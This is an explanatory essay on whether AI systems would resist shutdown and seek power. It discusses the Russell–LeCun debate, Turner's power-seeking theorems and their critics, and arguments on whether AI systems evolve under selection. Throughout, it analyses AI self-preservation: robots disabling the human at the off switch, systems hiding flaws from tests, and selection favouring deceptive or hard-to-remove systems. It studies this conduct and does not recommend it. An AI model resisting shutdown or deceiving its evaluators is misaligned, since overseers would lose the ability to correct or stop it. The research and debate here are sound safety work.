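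All of these suggestions raise r, the chance that retaliation stops the robot. With r = 0.02, V = 1 and no penalty or delay, disabling the human is worth 0.98 and leaving the human alone is worth 0.99, so the robot leaves the human alone. Unlike a fixed penalty, retaliation doesn't become a weaker deterrent when the coffee is more valuable. If the coffee is worth 100, the two options are worth 98 and 99, and the robot still leaves the human alone.

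However, retaliation deters the robot only if it is more likely to stop the robot than the human is. Suppose the human has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the switch, and retaliation has a two per cent chance of stopping the robot. The robot then prefers to stop the human, because doing so raises its chance of fetching the coffee from 50 to 98 per cent. The threat is therefore weakest after people have noticed that something is wrong and decided to shut the machine down, which is when they most need it.

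Impatience can also protect the human. If one step's delay leaves 98 per cent of the coffee's value, so that g = 0.98, the robot again compares 0.98 with 0.99 and doesn't stop to press the button. Russell's claim of "necessarily" is true of the model he described, in which pressing the button carries no penalty, but not of every robot that fetches coffee.

Zador added that an omnipotent robot would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. This did not reassure Russell, because a machine that nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. The robot would also have no reason to choose the force field out of kindness. Both methods would secure the coffee, so if the field took slightly longer to set up, the robot would choose the button.

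By this point the two were arguing about different claims. Russell had shown that a certain kind of robot would press the button, while Zador doubted that many robots would be of that kind. Russell compared Zador's objection to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 on the grounds that one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador replied that the killer robot was like the answer 642 and −638 when someone asks for two numbers that add up to 4, which is correct but not natural or likely. He guessed, without offering a calculation, that the cases in which killing all humans was the best strategy were close to "a set of measure 0", or almost none. Mathematicians later tried to prove theorems about how common such cases are among possible goals.

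LeCun also argued from biology that instrumental goals must be much weaker than hardwired ones, or orangutans would try to dominate one another. But the strength of an instrumental reason depends on the situation. In the example, stopping the human is worth p times V, the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of the task. This is tiny when the chance of shutdown is one per cent. When the chance is 90 per cent, the expected value is 1 if the robot stops the human and only 0.1 if it doesn't. An orangutan that lives alone may rarely face a comparable situation.

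### Whether anyone would build such a machine

LeCun denied that he had misunderstood instrumental convergence. He thought it would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared building such a machine to building a car without brakes. This is a claim about how engineers would behave, so calculations about the robot can't settle it.

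Russell answered that engineers do this all the time. The standard way of building AI assumes a fixed and known objective, and his example was social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the exchange. Russell thought this proved his case. Facebook had changed the objective because it was wrong, but only after giving it to a system that reached billions of people for hours every day.

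The episode supports each of them on a different point. It counts against LeCun's suggestion that only stupid people would deploy a bad objective, because Facebook employed very capable engineers. But it fits his view that people notice bad effects and correct them, which he called unremarkable. The correction was possible partly because the system that selected posts, like a coffee robot without a button, had no way to stop Facebook's staff from changing it. Its history is therefore weak evidence about whether people could correct a machine that had one.

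LeCun also wrote that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody set up fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but in his account they pursued profit and outmanoeuvred the people who tried to restrain them. The example shows that great harm can result from an objective that doesn't include harm. But people with human motives made the decisions, as in Hillis's example of corporations.

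Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thought the dispute was now about whether people could handle the mismatch between a machine's objective and human values. He said they might well be able to, but nobody could be sure. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential. Zador agreed with much of this and accepted that the problem was unsolved.

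LeCun ended by suggesting they might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that had a bad objective nobody could change and enough power to threaten humanity. Bengio worried about relying on later corrections because, as systems become more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react.

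### An incentive is not a prediction

The coffee robot protects itself even though its designers rewarded it only for fetching coffee. A machine can therefore protect itself without a survival instinct, whether evolved or engineered, which refutes the evolved-motive argument's conclusion about survival.

Russell has sometimes claimed more than this. In a *Vanity Fair* interview that LeCun quoted during the exchange, he said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, and that it would kill anyone who threatened it on the way to the coffee. A machine that wants to turn itself off is an exception to the first claim. The second claim fails when other reasons outweigh self-preservation, as they do in the example whenever the penalty, the delay or the risk of retaliation is large enough.

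In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes a similar objection to the general argument. Even if survival helps an agent reach one of its goals, it may not help with everything the agent values, since the agent may also care about what people want. He adds that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent with such goals would have reason to avoid causing one. Predicting disaster would require knowing which goals real systems will have and how much weight each will carry.

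*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises the question of how far machines would go in seeking power. Most people pursue money at some point in their lives, but very few go as far as taking over a country to get it. An argument for catastrophe has to show that machines would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and the fact that power is useful doesn't show that.

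Some defenders of Russell's side accept this limit. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people are a liability to a machine with any goal, whether or not the machine dislikes them, because they can override it. But it concedes that if we know the direction of this pressure and not its size, we can identify an incentive but can't predict what the machine will do. The one per cent chance of shutdown gives the coffee robot an incentive to disable the human, but a penalty of 0.02 for doing so is enough to outweigh it.

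### Boudry's conditional goals

The philosopher Maarten Boudry has revived the sceptical reply in a form that does not depend on safeguards against particular harms. In the Human Progress essay on HAL 9000, he argues that instrumental convergence relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". He also begins with chess engines, none of which resists being switched off just before delivering checkmate, even though an unplugged engine cannot checkmate anyone.

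Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off. His description and Boudry's can both be correct because they concern different machines. An ordinary chess engine searches through positions on the board, so no move it considers could protect its power cable. Omohundro's robot can predict what will happen to it in the wider world and act there. Boudry's example shows that a machine with a goal will resist shutdown only if it can also represent that shutdown and has some means of preventing it.

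In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures from those of digital systems. In his view, evolved goals persist across situations and belong to a self that wants to go on living, while programmed goals are narrow, depend on context and involve no self. The coffee robot doesn't fit this division. Its goal is very narrow and it has no sense of self, but it presses the button because its model of the world includes the human and the switch. Giving a chess engine such a model, along with the means to act on it, could create the same problem without making its goal any more like ours.

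Boudry also says that today's language models do nothing unless someone asks them to. One of his readers replied that this describes chatbots, but that AI agents now pursue goals by themselves for increasingly long periods. LeCun's 2019 remark that essentially no AI system was autonomous is outdated for the same reason.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence arguments assume an agent with one overriding goal. It argues that a truly intelligent agent would be flexible, and that AI systems learn from texts that express many different values. But this variety protects people only if some of the values concern people, because a robot that cared equally about coffee, chess and Bach would still have a reason to press the button.

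Boudry's main proposal is that designers should always make AI goals conditional and limited in time, so that a machine pursues its task only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. The condition about running helps less than it seems to, because the coffee robot already gets its reward only while it is running, which is why it resists being switched off.

Designers could instead reward the robot for the coffee it would have fetched. If it received a reward of 1 when someone switched it off, it could expect 1 whether or not it disabled the human, and would have no reason to press the button. But if the designers set that reward at 2 by mistake, the robot would receive more by getting itself switched off. They would have to set the reward correctly for every situation the robot might face.

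A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad sets out, generalises this difficulty and is probably the best answer to Boudry. Thornley imagines an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent someone from pressing it, or press it. He makes six assumptions about the agent, including that its preferences don't run in circles and that it cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will press it. So the agent leaves the button alone only if it is indifferent between the two outcomes, and few competent agents will be indifferent to whether they can continue their task.

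Boudry can avoid this problem, because he also suggests an explicit rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the machine's reward to zero. Under this rule, the machine's reward depends on whether it has interfered with the button, so one of Thornley's assumptions no longer holds. In the coffee example, the rule works better than a fixed penalty because disabling the human is worth nothing, however valuable the coffee is. Leaving the human alone is worth 0.99, or 99 if the coffee is worth 100.

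The rule still needs a way to detect resistance. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that resistance is detected, and a 90 per cent chance that the human switches the robot off if it doesn't resist. Then resisting is worth 0.2 and accepting shutdown is worth 0.1, so the robot resists. Locking a door or persuading the human to wait might not even count as resistance.

Thorstad doesn't think that the theorem rules out obedient machines. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when he asks. The dog's preference depends on whether he has asked, and a machine might have preferences of this kind too. But he argues that the technical solutions proposed so far make machines considerably worse at their tasks. Boudry says that it would obviously be foolish to design an AI that resists its own maker, but a company might be tempted to skimp on these solutions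 if they made its product worse than a competitor's. Thorstad wants to know how much real systems resist shutdown before deciding whether the loss in performance is worth accepting.

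## Whether most goals favour staying switched on

In his 2019 exchange with Russell, Zador guessed that killing everyone would be the best strategy for almost no goals, but neither of them had a way to count goals. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, and four colleagues worked one out and applied it to the milder question of how many of a machine's possible goals favour staying switched on.

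Turner, Smith and colleagues start from the same dispute in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), presented at a machine-learning conference in 2021. They cite LeCun, Zador and Pinker for the view that fear of power-seeking machines may be mere anthropomorphism. They answer that the layout of an environment can create a tendency to seek power, because some choices leave an agent with more options than others.

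### Measuring power

By power they mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, and handcuffs take it away. To put a number on it, they use a Markov decision process in which every state of the world carries a reward. A reward function is a list of those rewards, and it stands for a goal. The power of a state s is then

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

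R(s) is the reward for being in the state. V(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from that state onward if it makes the best possible choices. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward one step later is worth 99 per cent of the same reward now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in the state and can't change that. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. The formula then averages over many reward functions, because power is supposed to be useful for many goals.

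A hypothetical household robot can either shut down permanently or stay on and spend the rest of time gardening, playing chess or polishing silver. Each of these four outcomes has a random reward between 0 and 1. If the robot shuts down, it gets the reward for that outcome, which is 1/2 on average, so shutdown has a power of 1/2. If it stays on, it can pick the best of the other three rewards, which is 3/4 on average, so staying on has a power of 3/4.

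### Three reward functions in four

However, the robot acts on a single reward function, not on averages, and shutting down may earn the most under it. If the robot barely discounts the future, only the four permanent states matter to its choice. Suppose they carry rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards to the states. Shutdown gets the 0.9 in six of them, and in the other 18, or three-quarters, the robot does best by staying on. The same proportion holds if the four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, since each state is equally likely to get the highest.

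Turner and colleagues use the same kind of count to define "most reward functions". They take any reward function, list every way of reassigning its rewards to different states, and count how many of the resulting versions favour each option. They say that most reward functions favour an option if at least as many versions favour it as oppose it, so "most" can mean barely more than half. They concede in a footnote that counting every version equally is a choice, because designers may be more likely to specify some versions than others.

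Their two main results generalise the example. A state that offers more options has more power for most reward functions, and keeping options open tends to be the best choice. "More options" means that, after some relabelling of states, the larger set of possible futures contains a copy of the smaller one. They apply this reasoning to shutdown by considering an agent that cares about its long-run average reward. Such an agent tends to avoid ending up in any one permanent state when others are available, and shutdown is usually a single state with no way out.

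Nobody has given the robot a survival instinct. It gets no reward simply for being switched on, and in a quarter of cases it would choose to shut down. The coffee robot example shows that one particular goal can give a machine a reason to stay on, and the theorem extends this to most goals, under its assumptions.

One of those assumptions is that the robot is patient. If it cared only about the very next step, it would compare the reward for shutdown with the reward for the moment before it takes up gardening or chess. Each is equally likely to be higher, so the share of goals that favour staying on would fall from three in four to one in two.

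The majority also grows with the number of outcomes an agent can reach by staying on. If it could reach a thousand permanent states by staying on, and only shutdown otherwise, staying on would be best for 99.9 per cent of reward functions. The paper's example is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. A player who survives the next move can still reach thousands of outcomes, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real scoring.

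Some consequences of the theorem are harmless. A robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to smash the vase straight away, because that would rule out futures in which the vase is whole. An optimal agent also does not always take the route with more power. In an appendix, Turner's group describe an environment where one route has a power of 3/4 and another 2/3, yet the more powerful route is best for only a third of reward functions.

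### What Turner has said since

Turner's group proved their results for agents that choose perfectly in a finite environment they can fully observe, and trained systems rarely choose perfectly. The group write that the results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power, and that they don't yet understand when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

In September 2021 Turner told the podcast AXRP that maximising an objective seemed "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from an advanced AI. He has since said that the first paper wrongly treats reward as what a trained agent pursues. Developers use reward as a signal to shape a system, which may come out of training with some other aim.

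He kept working on the mathematics, though, and in 2022 he and Prasad Tadepalli published a sequel that drops the requirement of perfect choice. The sequel requires only that a change of goal can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. A household robot would also stay on three times in four if it picked at random among all outcomes above some standard, or if it tried to get the lowest reward it could.

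This makes the result more general, but it also shows that we can infer little about motives from the figure. A robot that picked one of the four outcomes at random would also stay on three times in four, without having any reason to. The figure reflects how many of the outcomes require staying on. It doesn't measure how much the robot would give up, or whom it would harm, to stay on.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

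David Thorstad's June 2026 paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that these agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

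Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Thorstad doesn't doubt that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent has many goals at once, and something that serves one may conflict with the others.

This point applies only partly to Turner's theorem. A reward function covers everything its agent cares about, so if the robot's function favours staying on, it does so with the robot's other concerns already counted. The theorem therefore supports a version of Goal Pursuit, limited to agents that choose perfectly and whose goals are spread evenly over the possibilities. Thorstad has three objections to the further step from there to catastrophe.

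He calls one of them premise shifting. People usually bring up resistance to shutdown to explain why nobody could stop a machine that was already trying to disempower humanity. But such resistance doesn't show that machines would try to disempower anyone. To connect the two, Turner's group conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also define power as only the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent could seek it in order to save the whales.

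The coffee robot example fills part of this gap, because if a person controls the switch, the robot may have to stop that person to stay on. But the theorem doesn't represent people as agents with plans of their own, and stopping one person is much less than disempowering everyone.

### Dreamland

Thorstad also doubts that the threat is durable, meaning hard for engineers to remove. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a network of harmless states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network, and it can only do things like count sheep there.

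Suppose that Dreamland has ten states and that the household robot can settle in any of them. With the three outside, that makes thirteen permanent states, each equally likely to carry the highest reward. The reasoning that earlier led the robot to the garden or the chessboard now leads it to Dreamland for 10 reward functions in 13, or about 77 per cent.

The measure of power gives an equally odd result. A machine that can only count sheep for the rest of time, but in ten different ways, would have more power than one that can garden and play chess. This is because the best of ten random draws averages 10/11, or about 0.91, against 3/4 for the robot that stays on in the house.

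Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive replies. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make machines safe. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are much alike and value them about equally. He sympathises with the second reply, but it abandons the method of counting each state as a separate outcome. If ten kinds of sheep-counting are worth the same to the robot, they count as one outcome, and Dreamland attracts one reward function in four, as shutdown did. One could then ask whether gardening, chess and polishing silver are three separate outcomes. If the robot valued them all equally, the share of reward functions that favour staying on would drop from three in four to one in two.

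A defender might answer that the outside world has far more states than any decoy engineers could build. With a million permanent states outside, a Dreamland of ten would attract only about one reward function in 100,000. But Thorstad can enlarge Dreamland too, since it is easy to give a computer more internal states. Adding states therefore can't settle the question, because the answer depends on which differences between states would matter to a real machine's goals, and the theorem doesn't specify those.

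### Goals a machine could easily have had

The most serious objection to reassigning rewards is that an agent acts on the values it has, so counting how many rearrangements of those values favour staying switched on doesn't directly predict its behaviour. The count would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the rearranged versions, so that a machine willing to shut down was a lucky result.

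Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who needs to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. It isn't plausible that he might easily have grown up with those values swapped, even though anyone can swap the numbers on paper. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 doesn't change this. With three crimes and one kind act, a crime gets the highest value in three rearrangements out of four, the same proportion as for the robot, but nobody would conclude that Thorstad had a 75 per cent chance of becoming a criminal.

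The comparison shows that it is a mistake to read three in four as a forecast. It doesn't show that machines will turn out well, because training a machine is not much like raising a child. Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong. In one experiment, an agent rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. He replies that such failures come from simple systems and fall far short of catastrophe, and that language models understand much more. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. That shows the model knew the right answer, but Soares and Yudkowsky worry about a machine that knows what people want and doesn't care.

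### Random desires and Russian roulette

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts much of Bostrom's position for the sake of argument. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, draws its desires at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices it would make more often than chance.

One of the three biases he finds is that Sia tends to prefer options that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average over several outcomes, so it is seldom the best or worst option available, while a sure thing can easily be either.

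Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose between prizes A and B, or change them in a way that will make it choose A. This gives three possible outcomes, and Sia keeps its desires in two of them. If Sia's valuations of the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so keeping its desires is best two times in three.

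Sia also tends to prefer options that allow more choices later. If there is a different prize on each of four days, and the game ends when Sia takes one, three of the four possible plans begin with waiting. The household robot's choice has the same structure.

Gallow does not find a general bias towards survival, resources or greater intelligence. He illustrates the point about survival with Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game and leaves it alive, or play a round with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices later, so random desires favour playing more often than not. In Turner's examples, the bias towards having options is also a bias towards survival because shutdown leaves nothing more to decide.

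He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, since people favour round numbers, but is very unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, and still be very unlikely to exterminate humanity.

Gallow's results depend on treating the value of each outcome as independent of the others. But a machine that wanted paperclips would presumably value two worlds with a million paperclips each about equally. In an online discussion of a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow agreed that critics should focus on his way of spreading probabilities over desires, and asked which distribution they would use instead. He also admitted that the biases he describes can conflict. An early step that opens up many later choices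 may also make the future less predictable, and he had no idea which effect would be stronger.

*The Veto Variable* avoids the problem by arguing from what an agent needs in order to persist, without using a distribution over goals. Other philosophers challenge the assumptions behind instrumental convergence. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support the version of the thesis that implies danger.

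### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the thesis against Gallow and against an earlier working paper by Thorstad, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He defines gaining power as becoming able to bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. If one option makes available every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If that option expands the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

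Survival fits this definition fairly well. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. An agent that survives can get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has others to choose from. Tarsney admits that this idealises a little. This account is compatible with Gallow's Russian roulette example, where the safe option keeps Sia alive but gives it nothing further to choose.

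Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Which option gives more power can depend on what the agent wants. For example, an agent might have two options that affect the chances of four possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving a chance of 1/3 for each of the rest. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other three equally will choose the first option, because it is then certain to get something it likes, while the second would give it a chance of only 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the four will choose the second, because it raises the chance of getting that outcome from 1/3 to 1/2.

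He expects convergence to predict more when a machine has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes, because almost any goal would benefit from that. It may predict rather little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power means giving up a quiet life. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. But if a group of friends ordering pizza would all go along with whatever anyone suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

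Tarsney makes almost no claims about how likely an agent is to seek power. He says a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would do so would be enough to worry about, and that the interesting calculation would be how often a machine would seek power when it had to give up a lot and had a limited chance of success.

Suppose the household robot's rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, but resisting shutdown lowers its reward by 0.25 at every later step, perhaps because people keep restricting it. Staying on is then best for about 50 per cent of reward functions instead of 75. If the reduction is 0.5, the share falls to about 27 per cent. Turner's theorem and Tarsney's proofs give a reason to expect that machines with very different goals will share some instrumental goals, quite possibly including staying in operation. To estimate how strongly a real system would pursue them,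 we would need to know what it values and what it would lose by resisting shutdown, and we can't work out either from the mathematics.

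## Whether AI systems can themselves evolve

The theorems about power do not establish which goals real machines will have, and evolution could help shape those goals. According to the evolved-motive argument, natural selection made animals selfish but has not acted on AI systems. Some biologists, philosophers and AI researchers accept the first claim but doubt the second. AI systems compete with one another, and developers keep and copy those that do well, so some form of selection may already act on them.

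People have expected machines to evolve for almost as long as they have known about evolution. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich recall that the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Boudry and Friederich instead compare AI, not humans, to domestic animals such as dogs.

### Hendrycks's argument

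In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals in a population must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so in principle languages or computer programs can evolve too.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023) that AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection. They will vary because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions, reuse their training data and imitate successful rivals. And some systems will spread much further than others because more people adopt them.

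Hendrycks's other premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfishness. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own traits spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent has selfish intentions. He imagines two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and one so embedded in a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. People will switch off the first more readily, so the second is more likely to survive and serve as a model for later systems. In another example, one company forbids its AI to break the law, while another only tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to do better and other companies to copy it.

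These systems could become dangerous without reasoning about shutdown the way the coffee robot does. The entangled system may not predict anything. It lasts because it is hard to remove, like a weed with deep roots.

Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly, however. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, even though the employer may have bought it for that purpose. It is easy to believe that AI systems will become selfish in this sense, but it doesn't follow that they will take power from the people who buy them. That would require selection to keep favouring dangerous traits after people had noticed them.

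### Dogs and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet breeders have produced many dogs that are meek, obedient and slow to bite. An aggressive dog often leaves no puppies because its owners put it down or keep it from mating. Hendrycks's evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed.

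They explain how the two cases differ with a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, so a process can be more or less Darwinian. In a textbook case, copying is accurate but not perfect, changes are mostly small, and success depends on an individual's own traits. Other cases meet only some of these criteria. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves without mutating, so selection has no new variants to act on.

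On this view, AI development differs substantially from the textbook case of evolution. Engineers sometimes replace a whole design instead of changing it slightly. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so traits spread between lineages as well as from parent to offspring. Most importantly for Boudry and Friederich, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they decide which results to keep.

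A less Darwinian process is not necessarily safer. Bacteria also pass genes to one another as well as to their offspring, which is one way they acquire resistance to antibiotics. Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends mainly on foresight and on who controls reproduction, which is also how they distinguish domestic animals from feral ones. House cats fall in between, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated by this standard, because people decide which ones to develop and release. OpenAI, for example, developed GPT-5 rather than letting GPT-4 make slightly altered copies of itself that competed in the wild.

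The authors warn that "domesticated" AI systems could still be dangerous. An army could select them for their ability to kill, as some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness. The authors also point out that a system that escaped human control might plan its own development. Its evolution would then not be blind either, but that would be little comfort to people because the system would choose its successors by its own criteria.

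They concede to Hendrycks that if superintelligent AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time or money, selection could favour those that resisted being switched off or reprogrammed, and human societies would be in grave danger.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this danger may be getting close. Their 2026 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences is about evolvable AI, meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, humans control reproduction and set the criteria for success in a "breeder" scenario, while in an "ecosystem" scenario selection arises from an open environment. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated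 and feral AI.

Boudry answered the paper in May 2026 with an essay published in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* and on his own site as *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He quotes the paper at length and describes its examples. One is Tierra, a digital world sealed off from other computers, where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. No one specifies what counts as success, but the process has produced parasites, parasites that live off other parasites, and deception.

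Examples like this help explain why the three authors think AI could be dangerous before it matches human intelligence. They call human-level intelligence an arbitrary threshold and consider the point at which AI systems become complex enough to evolve further complexity by themselves more critical. After that, attempts at control could make matters worse. An antibiotic that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and a measure that removed most self-copying AI systems would likewise leave those best at evading it. LeCun's point that a virus can kill without being intelligent may also apply to an evolving AI.

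The authors say that some current techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Their example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes a program that writes code, has a language model produce a new version, and tests whether that version does anything new and useful. The system also improves its ability to improve itself. Boudry replies that this process is still a form of breeding, because the programs reproduce according to their scores on coding tests that humans chose.

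A second disagreement concerns who the breeders are. When a developer publishes an AI model's parameters, anyone can copy and alter the model. The three authors think that selection by so many people with different aims resembles ecology more than husbandry. A company might select for docility, a social media platform for engagement, and a criminal for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders with no common plan. He thinks varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish.

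He is right that having many breeders is not the same as having none, but breeders with different aims can still favour the same trait. People who bred dogs for hunting, herding and company presumably all preferred dogs that tolerated humans. If persistence made AI systems better at most jobs, users with different jobs might all select for it, and the systems might also persist when people tried to interrupt their work.

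### What a breeder can observe

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that breeders selected farm animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easily people can control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may narrow the gap between humans and AI that makes control possible. The NESS (2026), a science blog, adds that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves. Dogs partly answer the objection about traits, since breeders selected them for docility, which does affect control, but they don't answer the objection about intelligence because they have never been more intelligent than their breeders.

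Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But chess programs analyze only the board, so their history is weak evidence about a system that understands the people testing it.

Breeders may also struggle to select for something they can only partly observe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that developers can judge complex systems only by their "phenotype", their outward behaviour, and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. A system that fails badly once in 10,000 tasks, for example, has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without such a failure. Over a million tasks, it would fail about a hundred times.

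Boudry concedes that this is "not without risk", but replies that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about their genes. This shows that breeders can succeed by watching behaviour alone, but dog breeders had advantages that AI developers may lack. Owners lived with their dogs for years, and a dog that bit someone did harm in only one place. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and all of them may have the same flaw.

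More troublingly, selection could leave behind the flaws that tests cannot detect. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 would harm people in certain circumstances. Tests expose 90, which developers discard. The other ten pass, and would pass the same tests again. If they are no more useful than the 900 harmless systems, they remain about one per cent of the population. But if the flaw also makes them more useful, so that developers make 10 per cent more copies of each flawed system than of each harmless one in every generation, the flawed systems will outnumber the harmless ones after 48 generations. This could happen even if none of the systems wanted to deceive anyone.

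Boudry and Friederich argue that for natural selection to produce deceptive AI, systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. In his May essay, Boudry adds that AI companies respond to apparent deception by retraining their models. Retraining works for deception the companies can detect, but rewarding a system for no longer looking deceptive may make it honest or make it better at hiding its deception.

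Boudry and Friederich also consider a system clever enough to work out how people are selecting it and to conceal its selfishness. They say this threatens to make the argument circular, since the system would have to be selfish already. But a system could have an instrumental reason to deceive its makers without being selfish. The coffee robot would have one if failing a test meant its makers would change its goal. Selection could then spread deception that it had not created. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper, so they don't consider how it might combine with selection.

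### Whether markets select what users want

Boudry thinks that customers, companies and regulators push AI towards obedience and helpfulness, sometimes to the point of flattery. Hendrycks expects competition to reward systems that cut corners. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested a small part of this disagreement by letting language models compete to do arithmetic.

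Each simulated market had 20 agents, all running the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. Over 25 rounds, the agents multiplied and subtracted five-digit numbers. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, and an agent with the new prompt replaced the bankrupt one. The agents never learned the payment rules or how well they had done, and they had no memory, so they could not plan to exploit the market.

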